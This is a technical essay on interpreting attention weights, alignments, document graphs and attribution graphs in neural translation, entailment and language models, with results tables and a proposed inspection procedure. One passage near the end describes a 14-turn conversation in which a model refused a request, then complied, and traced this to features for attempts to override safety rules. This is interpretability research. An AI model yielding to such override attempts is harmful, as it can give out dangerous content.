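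A model proposes four links. It links "He" and "not" correctly, "did" to "hat", and "laugh" to the full stop. Two of its links are among the sure ones and three are among the possible ones, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 1 − 5/7 = 0.29. If it had linked "laugh" to "gelacht", the rate would have been zero.

The error rate measures agreement with the human aligners, not what the model used. English needs "did" in this sentence because of "not", and the model may have written "did" for that reason alone. If so, the link to "hat" would lower the error rate but wrongly explain the model's choice.

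For some purposes, only agreement matters. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2022 tutorial, lists transferring annotations from one language to another as a major use of alignments. For this purpose, *TransAlign* (2025) extracts links from the encoder of a translation model, and it aligns content words better than existing aligners do. These links don't explain the model's translations, because the encoder doesn't choose the words.

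### Early signs of a mismatch

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared attention with the output of fast-align, a statistical aligner. For each word of a translation, they checked whether the source word chosen by fast-align was also the one with the highest attention weight. The two matched for 72.5 to 78.0 percent of words in five of six translation directions, but for only 14.9 percent from German to English.

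Koehn and Knowles show a German-English example in which every link appears to be off by one position. The translations were good, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. Perhaps the model took the information it needed from a neighbouring word's vector, so the link points to a word that looks wrong to a reader.

Disagreement with fast-align isn't always an error. Koehn and Knowles point out that a model translating a verb may also attend to the verb's subject and object, which help determine its meaning. We wouldn't expect an aligner to draw those links.

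As with text classifiers, different weights can give the same output. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows two clearly different grids of weights that yield the same translated word.

### Wrong links with a function

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) investigated what the wrong links do. They trained a German-English transformer with six layers of four attention heads each on 1.9 million sentence pairs. To extract an alignment, they averaged the weights of the heads in a layer and linked each English token to the German token with the highest average. They scored the links against human alignments for 508 sentence pairs.

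At each step, the model reads the previous English word and predicts the next one, so the weights can be matched to either word. The table shows the alignment error rate in percent for both choices.

| Method | Word being predicted | Word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Weights combined with vector lengths | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Weights, ignoring the end tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
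| The same, giving influential heads more say | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| GIZA++, a statistical aligner | 21.0 | 21.0 |

The second column looks better, but it reveals little about why the model chooses the next word, because it shows that the model can match an English word it has already received to its German counterpart. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore based their analysis on the first column, where the error rate is more than twice that of GIZA++.

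In that setting, 60.6 percent of the errors were links to the German sentence's final punctuation mark or its end-of-sentence token. These tokens seem useless for choosing a word, but the model attends to them because of the vectors that the attention weights multiply. The vector of the end-of-sentence token has a length of almost zero.

For example, suppose the vector for "Kollegen" (colleagues) has length 5 and the vector for the end marker has length 0.1. If 90 percent of the attention is on "Kollegen" and 10 percent on the end marker, the German sentence contributes a vector of length about 4.5. If the percentages are reversed, the length is at most 0.6. The model adds this vector to what it has computed from the English words so far, so attending to the end marker lets it mostly skip the German sentence. Models from all five training runs, each with a different seed, skipped the German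 sentence this way, though one used the final punctuation mark instead of the end marker.

To check this another way, Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured how much each predicted English word depended on the German text and how much on the English text. They added slight random noise to the input vectors of the German words, left the English words alone and recorded how much the probability of the next English word varied. Then they repeated the test with noise added only to the English words.

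One test sentence begins by addressing "ladies and gentlemen". When predicting "gentlemen", the model relied heavily on the preceding English words, and gradients pointed to "ladies" in particular. It also attended strongly to the end of the German sentence at this step. The model wrote the surname "Burtone" in three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the German text, while the later ones also depended on the pieces before them.

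A human aligner would probably link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen". That link would lower the error rate, but it would hide that the model mostly completed a familiar English phrase.

The pattern also held for whole classes of words. Among prepositions and similar words, 49.1 percent had more than half their attention on the end tokens, compared with 12.4 percent of verbs and 6.8 percent of numerals. This makes sense because the "for" in "thanking Mr Burtone for his report" follows largely from "thanking", while a number has to come from the source.

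Ignoring the end tokens reduced the error rate from 47.7 to 39.3 percent, so the model's weaker links often point to sensible words. But an alignment drawn without the end tokens leaves out the evidence that the model hardly used the source for some words. Such a drawing should at least show how much attention went to the omitted tokens.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that this kind of attention is well suited to interpreting translation models, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that the weights and vector lengths together indicate how much a word draws on the source and how much on the translation so far. The weights are weaker evidence about which source word mattered, because the encoder has already mixed the source words. The comparison with the noise test rests largely on one sentence. A more direct test would move the attention for "gentlemen" from the end marker to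 "Kollegen" and see whether the probability of "gentlemen" changes.

### Alignment heads in large language models

A large language model receives the source text, the instructions and the translation so far in a single prompt, and it has no attention layer reserved for the source. But some of its attention heads still track word alignments closely. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) used such heads in Google's Gemma-4 for live speech translation. They had another language model align sample sentences, then scored each head by how often its highest weight fell on the correct source word.

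For English-to-German translation, the eight best heads together found the correct word 90.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for all 336 heads. The gap was larger for Italian and Chinese. But when the model drafted a word, only about 17 percent of the attention went to the source text. Another 81 percent went to other parts of the prompt, such as the instructions and the translation so far, which a grid of source words against translated words doesn't show.

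The system withholds a drafted word if its alignment link points too far beyond the speech received so far. The rule uses nothing else, so the alignment fully explains why the system withheld a word. It does not explain in the same way why Gemma drafted that word.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested whether such links affect which word a model chooses. One task concerned pronouns such as "it", which can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German. The model was right if it gave the correct pronoun a higher probability than the wrong ones.

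In EuroLLM, a translation-capable model with 1.7 billion parameters, one head attended strongly from the German pronoun to the English one. Maka and colleagues set the weight of this link to values between 0.01 and 0.99, but accuracy never changed by a statistically significant amount. They suspect that other heads with similar links compensated. Forcing a different head to attend to the English pronoun raised accuracy from 83.1 to 86.7 percent. A high average weight was therefore not a reliable sign that a link affected accuracy.

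The heads with such links may still be needed as a group. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deactivating crucial heads significantly affects translation, and that some of the crucial heads attend mainly to the source text. Here too, an inspector should test similar links in groups as well as one by one.

### One-to-one links between two sentences

Entailment models raise the same problem without a change of language. Niculae and colleagues tested SparseMAP, their method for averaging over a short list of structures, in an entailment network called ESIM. The network works in five steps:

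1. An LSTM reads each sentence and produces a vector for every word.
2. The network scores every pair of words from the two sentences.
3. Softmax turns the scores into weights.
4. Each word's vector is combined with a weighted average of the words linked to it.
5. A second LSTM reads the results, and the network predicts the label.

Niculae and colleagues replaced the softmax in the third step with one of two structured alignments. The sequential version links each word of one sentence to a word of the other and learns how far the links tend to jump from one word to the next. The matching version allows each word at most one partner in any single alignment. The table shows accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the share of word pairs with nonzero weight.

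| Alignment | MultiNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.05 (100%) | 86.52 (100%) |
| Sequential | 75.54 (13%) | 86.62 (19%) |
| Matching | 76.13 (8%) | 86.05 (15%) |

The structured versions used about 5 to 12 times fewer links than softmax and lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. On each dataset, one of them was slightly more accurate.

A limit on the number of links can also produce meaningless links. For example, "The film is not funny" and "The reviewer disliked the film" both have five words, so a complete matching pairs every word in one with a word in the other. "Disliked" corresponds to "not funny" but can be paired with only one of those words, so the other must be paired with a leftover word such as "reviewer". SparseMAP can divide "disliked" between "not" and "funny" by averaging several matchings, but each matching still has to pair the leftover words.

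Words without a link can still influence the label in this network. The first LSTM mixes the words of each sentence before the alignment, every word keeps its own vector in the fourth step, and the second LSTM processes all of these vectors. The alignment controls only what passes directly from one sentence to the other. In the example that Niculae and colleagues print, the softmax, sequential and matching models produced different grids, and all correctly predicted "neutral".

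### Predicting from the linked text only

Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, tried to close these side routes. They used optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of points to another as cheaply as possible. Here the points are the words or sentences of two texts, and the cost of a link is high if their vectors are dissimilar. The method chooses the amounts P_ij to minimize

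Σ C_ij · P_ij

where C_ij is the cost of linking unit i to unit j. Each unit has a fixed amount to send or receive.

For texts with n and m units, there is always a solution with at most n + m − 1 links. With four sentences in one text and six in the other, such a solution uses at most 9 of the 24 possible links. Swanson and colleagues reduce the number further by adding dummy units, which can be linked to without penalty.

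To get exactly two links in this example, they add four dummies to the shorter text and two to the longer one, so that both have eight units, and require one-to-one links. Each real link adds to the total being minimized, so the optimal solution links as many sentences as possible to dummies. Four sentences of the longer text are linked to the dummies in the shorter one, and two sentences of the shorter text to the dummies in the longer one. The two remaining sentences in each text must then be linked to those in the other.

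They tested the method on finding similar forum posts and finding news articles about the same story. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked texts that were correct matches and the average number of links.

| Method | Forum posts | Links | News articles | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 88.0 | 23 | 96.3 | 637 |
| Sparse attention | 88.3 | 19 | 97.1 | 330 |
| Transport without dummies | 86.1 | 8 | 97.2 | 48 |
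| Transport, one-to-one | 83.9 | 4 | 96.8 | 19 |
| Transport, fixed number | 87.8 | 2 | 96.6 | 6 |

Fixing the number of links lowered the score by at most half a point compared with the better attention model. The one-to-one rule lowered it by about four points on forum posts, so the kind of limit matters as well as the number of links.

On entailment, the version with three links was 81.3 percent accurate, against 82.1 percent for ordinary attention. When Swanson and colleagues removed all attention weights below a tiny threshold, the attention model's accuracy fell to 76.3 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that model was not trained to work without its small weights. But the drop shows that a drawing of only the larger weights would have left out something the model used.

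The number of links partly reflects the researchers' judgment. Swanson and colleagues chose it for each dataset by looking at alignments on validation data, although they report that performance was robust to the choice. A display with two links therefore doesn't show that the texts had only two relevant connections. In ratings, which measure plausibility, eight annotators preferred these alignments overall to those from attention, mostly because they were less repetitive, but found the attention links more relevant.

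How much the unlinked text can influence the output depends on the task. For forum posts and news articles, the network encodes each sentence separately, and the final score is the total cost of the links. A reader can therefore see exactly how much each link contributed, but not why the encoder treated two sentences as similar. An unlinked sentence can change the score only by gaining a link, for example if a small change in its wording made it a better match than a sentence now in use.

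In entailment models, the alignment links words, but the encoder has already mixed information between them, so masking the unlinked words after encoding doesn't fully remove their influence. An inspector can instead delete an unlinked word before the encoder reads the sentence and keep the links the same. For example, if the network links only "film" and "funny" in "The film is not funny" to the other sentence, the inspector can delete "not". If the predicted label changes, the alignment left out a word that the prediction depended on.

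## Reading inferred structures in long texts

A reader can check every link in an alignment that has only two or three. A graph over all the sentences of a document is usually too large for that, so researchers thin it before anyone looks at it. How they thin it affects what a reader takes to be the model's reasons. The document graphs of Bugueño and de Melo are a good example, because *From Global to Local* rebuilt them with a different form of attention and compared graphs with and without thinning.

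### Building a document graph

The method trains two networks in turn. A ready-made encoder first converts each sentence into a vector independently. An attention model then learns to classify documents from these vectors. In the 2025 version, each sentence can attend to every other sentence, while in the sliding-window version it can attend only to sentences within a certain distance. The researchers discard this model's predictions and use its attention weights to build a graph of each document. A graph attention network then learns to classify documents from these graphs, updating each sentence's vector with information from the sentences linked to it.

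Two filters thin out the graph. The mean-bound filter keeps links whose weight is somewhat above the average for that sentence, and the max-bound filter keeps only links close to the sentence's highest weight. With the margin measured in standard deviations, the rules are

mean-bound: keep the link if w_ij > mean_i + δ · s_i

max-bound: keep the link if w_ij > max_i − δ · s_i

Here w_ij is the weight sentence i gives to sentence j, and mean_i, max_i and s_i are the average, maximum and standard deviation of sentence i's weights. Bugueño and de Melo set the tolerance δ to 0.5. The table applies the rules to two invented sentences, each with its attention divided among five others.

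| Attention weights | Mean-bound keeps | Max-bound keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.22 |

The first sentence's attention is clearly uneven and the second's is almost even, yet both get the same number of links because each sentence has its own threshold. A drawing without the weights would make the two look equally selective. The max-bound filter also leaves out 60 percent of the first sentence's attention and 78 percent of the second's.

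The result also depends on the tolerance δ. If δ is 1 instead of 0.5, the mean-bound filter keeps one of the first sentence's links and the max-bound filter keeps two, the reverse of what the table shows.

The sliding-window version then makes two repairs. It merges sentences with identical vectors into one node, and when a sentence is linked only to itself, it splits the weight of that self-link equally between the previous sentence and the next one. A self-link of 0.6 becomes two links of 0.3. In a drawing, these look like learned connections between neighbours, although the attention model had not linked the sentence to either one.

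### How large the graphs are

The next table shows the average sizes of the 2025 graphs for BBC news articles, articles labelled by whether they are hyperpartisan (blindly one-sided), and scientific papers. The last column shows how many edges there would be if every sentence were linked to every other. For the scientific papers, it assumes a paper of exactly 510 sentences.

| Documents | Sentences | Edges, max-bound | Edges, mean-bound | Edges, every pair |
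|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 19 | 66 | 246 | 482 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 19 | 57 | 330 | 711 |
| Scientific papers | 510 | 1,092 | – | about 260,000 |

These counts apparently include each link twice, once in each direction, because the same papers list 36.6 edges for a simple chain over 19.3 sentences. Drawing the graph of a BBC article would therefore take roughly 33 to 123 lines, and drawing that of a scientific paper about 550. The mean-bound graphs for scientific papers were too computationally demanding for Bugueño and de Melo to use.

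Sliding-window attention reduced the mean-bound graphs to 152 edges for BBC articles and 183 for hyperpartisan news. The max-bound graphs stayed about the same size for news and grew to 1,282 edges for scientific papers.

A graph is harder to read than its number of links suggests, because information can pass along several links in a row, and a network with three layers lets it travel three. The mean-bound graphs for hyperpartisan news have about nine links per sentence, so around 700 three-step routes lead to each sentence. The 2025 network then averages all the sentence vectors to predict the label, so even a sentence with no links can affect the prediction.

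The max-bound graphs for scientific papers are sparser, with about 5 percent more edges than a chain. In plots of the links in sample documents, the first and last sentences stand out, especially in scientific papers. This pattern should be compared with trivial shapes, as with vacuous trees.

### What a filter removes

Whether a filter hides links that the network used depends on when researchers apply it. Bugueño and de Melo filter the graph before they train the graph network, so the network never receives the removed links, and the filtered graph shows every link the network can use. But if a network runs on an unfiltered graph and researchers filter only the drawing, the drawing may leave out links that affected the label.

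The accuracy figures roughly indicate how useful the removed links are. All numbers are percentages, and the sliding-window rows show the best result from many settings.

| Graph | BBC news | Hyperpartisan news | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain in sentence order | 99.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| Links to two sentences on each side | 99.8 | 92.1 | 87.9 |
| Every pair, equal weights | 99.9 | 94.6 | – |
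| 2025 graph, mean-bound | 99.9 | 95.0 | – |
| 2025 graph, max-bound | 99.6 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Sliding window, unfiltered | 100.0 | 95.0 | – |
| Sliding window, mean-bound | 100.0 | 94.8 | – |
| Sliding window, max-bound | 99.9 | 95.5 | 92.2 |

On BBC news, nearly every graph gives almost perfect results, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one graph over another. Averaged over all settings, the unfiltered graphs did best on this dataset with every method of normalizing the attention weights, but by about half a point at most.

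On hyperpartisan news, the averages depend on the method of normalization:

| Normalization | Unfiltered | Mean-bound | Max-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.3 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Softmax, sharpened during training | 91.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| ReLU | 92.0 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Sigmoid | 91.8 | 92.3 | 92.2 |

With ordinary softmax, filtering lowered performance by about 2.5 points, so the removed links seem to have been useful. With the other methods, filtering made little difference or helped slightly.

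The removed links may also have been useful simply because there were so many of them. The unfiltered graphs have more edges than a complete graph (537 compared with 482 on BBC news), so they seem to connect almost every pair of sentences. On hyperpartisan news, a complete graph with equal weights reached 94.6 percent, 0.4 points less than the best unfiltered graph. An unfiltered graph can therefore predict well even if its individual weights reveal little about why.

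The learned links also add little accuracy on hyperpartisan news. Without a graph network, both the 2025 and the sliding-window versions of the attention model were about 76 percent accurate. Graph networks trained on the attention models' links reached about 95 percent, but a graph network trained on a plain chain reached 92.6 percent.

The clearest evidence for the learned links comes from the scientific papers, where they beat the chain by more than four points. But the graphs of these papers are also the hardest to read. And because the researchers did not train networks on unfiltered graphs of these papers, the results don't show how much the filter removed.

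The same gap exists for US government reports, which average 300 sentences. The task was to choose sentences for a summary, and the researchers again found unfiltered graphs too computationally demanding. The best max-bound graph scored 56.9 on an F1 measure that weights chosen and rejected sentences equally, compared with 53.4 for the chain and 48.2 for the best mean-bound graph. The choice of filter alone therefore determined whether the best learned graph beat the chain. This is consistent with the earlier observation that learned graphs were on average no better than simple ones for this task.

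### Other settings that change the picture

Softmax tends to produce graphs with a few heavily connected hubs, at about the same accuracy as graphs without them. The same scores can produce different graphs, depending on how they are converted to weights. Suppose a sentence's scores for four others are 3, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of sentences. The sigmoid version subtracts the logarithm of the number of sentences from each score, then converts each result separately to a value between zero and one.

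| Score | Softmax | ReLU | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |

Softmax would make the second link hardly visible next to the first, while sigmoid would make it almost half as thick as the first. If many sentences have their highest-scoring link to the same sentence, softmax makes that sentence look like the centre of the document. Training would also adapt the scores to the method, so the difference in a trained model could be larger or smaller.

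The size of the attention window also limits what a reader can find. *From Global to Local* tested windows from 10 to 50 percent of the document's length on hyperpartisan news, as well as full attention. Average accuracy stayed between 91.2 and 93.0 percent. A narrow window can prevent the graph from linking the opening and closing sentences, however closely they are related. If a graph with a narrow window shows only local links, a reader can't tell from it whether distant sentences are connected.

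### Graphs that change from layer to layer

Each document so far has had one graph, but a graph attention network calculates its own weights for the graph's links at every layer. A three-layer network therefore has three sets of weights for the same links, and none of them has to match the attention weights that produced the graph. A link with a high weight in the original graph may have almost no weight in the second layer.

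Other models infer the structure itself several times, as Liu, Titov and Lapata's summarizer does with its trees. Suppose such a model links sentence C mostly to A in the first pass and mostly to B in the second. The second structure is closer to the output, but the first pass may have moved information from A into C, and the second may have carried it on to B. A reader who sees only the last structure would miss A's contribution.

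Averaging the passes doesn't solve this, because the average doesn't show the order of the steps. It is better to keep one picture per pass and test them separately. For example, an inspector can cut the link from A to C in the first pass and then run the rest of the model in two ways:

- Keep the second structure as it was. Any change in the output then comes from information that travelled over the link.
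- Let the model compute the second structure again. The change now also includes the link's effect on which later links the model inferred.

If the output stays the same in the first test but changes in the second, the link affected the output by shaping the later structure. The test then has to be repeated for each pass, which makes a large graph even harder to inspect.

### Attribution graphs for language models

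Researchers who study large language models face the same problem of size. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at one output token. The nodes are mainly input tokens and features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node directly affects another. Researchers calculate the graph after the model has run, using a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model. Unlike an inferred structure, the graph plays no part in the model's computation.

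These graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph explains only 20 percent less of the behaviour. But the smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group similar features by hand and describe only the main paths.

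The main account of the method reports no maximum prompt length, but later work is often limited to short texts. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts of more than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph. The evidence in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* comes from short factual prompts, and the paper does not claim that it extends to long chains of reasoning.

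Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, make longer texts manageable by using one set of features for each turn of a conversation instead of one for each token. They estimate that this reduces the number of possible nodes for a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens from 128,000 to about 5,000. The graph for a real 14-turn conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. They pruned it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, then picked out a small part by hand.

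In that conversation, the model refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The hand-picked graph connected the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. Using features for single tokens connected it to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead. The first explanation makes more sense to a reader, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is correct.

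Der and colleagues also tested their edges by strengthening one feature and measuring the change in another. The changes agreed substantially with the edge weights, but less so as conversations got longer, and less for turn-averaged features than for single-token ones. The conversations had two, four or six turns, so the test doesn't show how reliable the edges are after 14 turns.

Another of their experiments shows why a large share of influence should be compared with a baseline. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The related paragraph's share of the influence rose in all eight cases, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points compared with a neutral question. The paragraph on arithmetic, for example, went from 6.2 to 7.0 percent when the question was a multiplication. The paragraph about the model's identity had 20.2 percent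 even with the neutral question. A reader who looked only for the largest share would probably have picked the identity paragraph for the multiplication too.

Grouping features by hand is slow, but language models can now do some of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features from their descriptions. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. In 97 of 100 prompts that required an intermediate fact to find a capital city, it formed a group for that fact. This makes it practical to inspect many more graphs, and Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000. But a group with a clear label can still be unimportant for the output, so the groups also need a removal test.

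### Whether the picture helps a reader

The most direct test of a display is whether people can predict or correct a model better with it than without it. Some experiments have given people easier tasks. Swanson and colleagues' annotators rated alignments, and the students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment judged whether gender had influenced a prediction. Neither group had to predict what a model would do with a changed text. *From Global to Local* evaluates its graphs by how well networks perform with them, which doesn't show what a reader would learn from the graphs.

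Even experts can mislabel the features in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds numbers, where they could check every feature against all possible inputs. They found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on example texts alone. For instance, they had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common in less orderly domains.

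A study of document graphs could give three groups of readers the same long documents and the model's labels. One group would see no graph, another would see the inferred graph, and a third would see a decoy graph with the same number of links. Each reader would then predict whether deleting a certain section changes the label. If the decoy helps as much as the inferred graph, readers are probably benefiting from the layout or from being prompted to think about sections. If both graphs make readers more confident but not more accurate, showing them does harm.

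A study could test whether a graph helps people correct a model by showing readers wrong predictions and asking them to choose one passage to edit. The better display is the one that leads to more corrected labels.

### A procedure for reading a large graph

An inspector explaining a single decision can skip most of the graph. In an invented example, a classifier labels a scientific paper "computer vision" with a probability of 0.80. The paper has 510 sentences in eight sections and 546 links.

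A question about one prediction, such as "Which links raise the probability of computer vision?", has an answer that readers can check, unlike "How does the model understand this paper?" If the nearest alternative is "artificial intelligence", the difference between the two probabilities may be even more informative.

Before looking at individual links, the inspector should remove all of them at once, leaving each sentence only its own vector. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78, the links hardly matter and there is no reason to draw them. A fall to 0.30 would show that the prediction depends on the links, so they would be worth inspecting.

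If the sentences are grouped by section, a text with eight sections has 36 groups of links, 8 within a section and 28 between two sections. Removing each group in turn takes 36 runs of the model instead of 546. Links within a group can have opposite effects that cancel out, so it is worth splitting the larger groups and testing the parts. Readers can also judge a link between "Methods" and "Results" more easily than one between sentences 212 and 347.

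**An inspector can keep only the links whose removal changes the prediction.** Suppose two groups with 40 links in total have a clear effect when removed, larger than that of random groups of the same size. The inspector keeps these links and discards the rest. Removing groups in pairs is also useful, since one group may make up for the loss of the other.

Choosing links by their individual strength can miss much of an effect in a large graph. A hundred routes that each carry 0.5 percent of the effect together carry half of it, but a filter that drops everything below 1 percent would remove them all. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes how to remove weak edges from a graph over tokens to reduce clutter, and how to add up a prompt token's influence through all the tokens generated in between. An inspector should add up the influence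 first, on the full graph, so that weak but numerous routes still count.

**Report how much of the effect remains.** The inspector runs the model again with only the links in the reduced picture and calculates

share retained = (p_kept − p_none) / (p_all − p_none)

where p_all, p_kept and p_none are the probabilities with all links, with the kept links and with no links. The results for this paper might be:

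| Links in the graph | Probability of "computer vision" | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| All 546 | 0.80 | 100% |
| The 40 chosen by removal | 0.70 | 80% |
| The 40 with the highest attention weights | 0.45 | 30% |
| 40 at random | 0.38 | 16% |
| None | 0.30 | 0% |

A picture of the 40 chosen links would be fair with the caption "40 of 546 links, 80 percent of the effect". A picture of the 40 links with the highest attention weights would look just as neat, but those links account for less than a third of the effect. The random links provide a baseline. If the inspector tried many sets of links before choosing one, the baseline should be the best of equally many random sets, since some set will do well by luck.

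This share applies to one trained network and one document. The accuracy figures for filtered graphs can't replace it, because the researchers trained a new network for each kind of graph, and that network could learn to make predictions without the missing links.

Some predictions depend on too many links to show in a small diagram. If the inspector needs 400 links to retain 80 percent of the effect, reporting that number and the effect of each section is more accurate than drawing the 40 strongest links and letting readers assume that those links explain the label.
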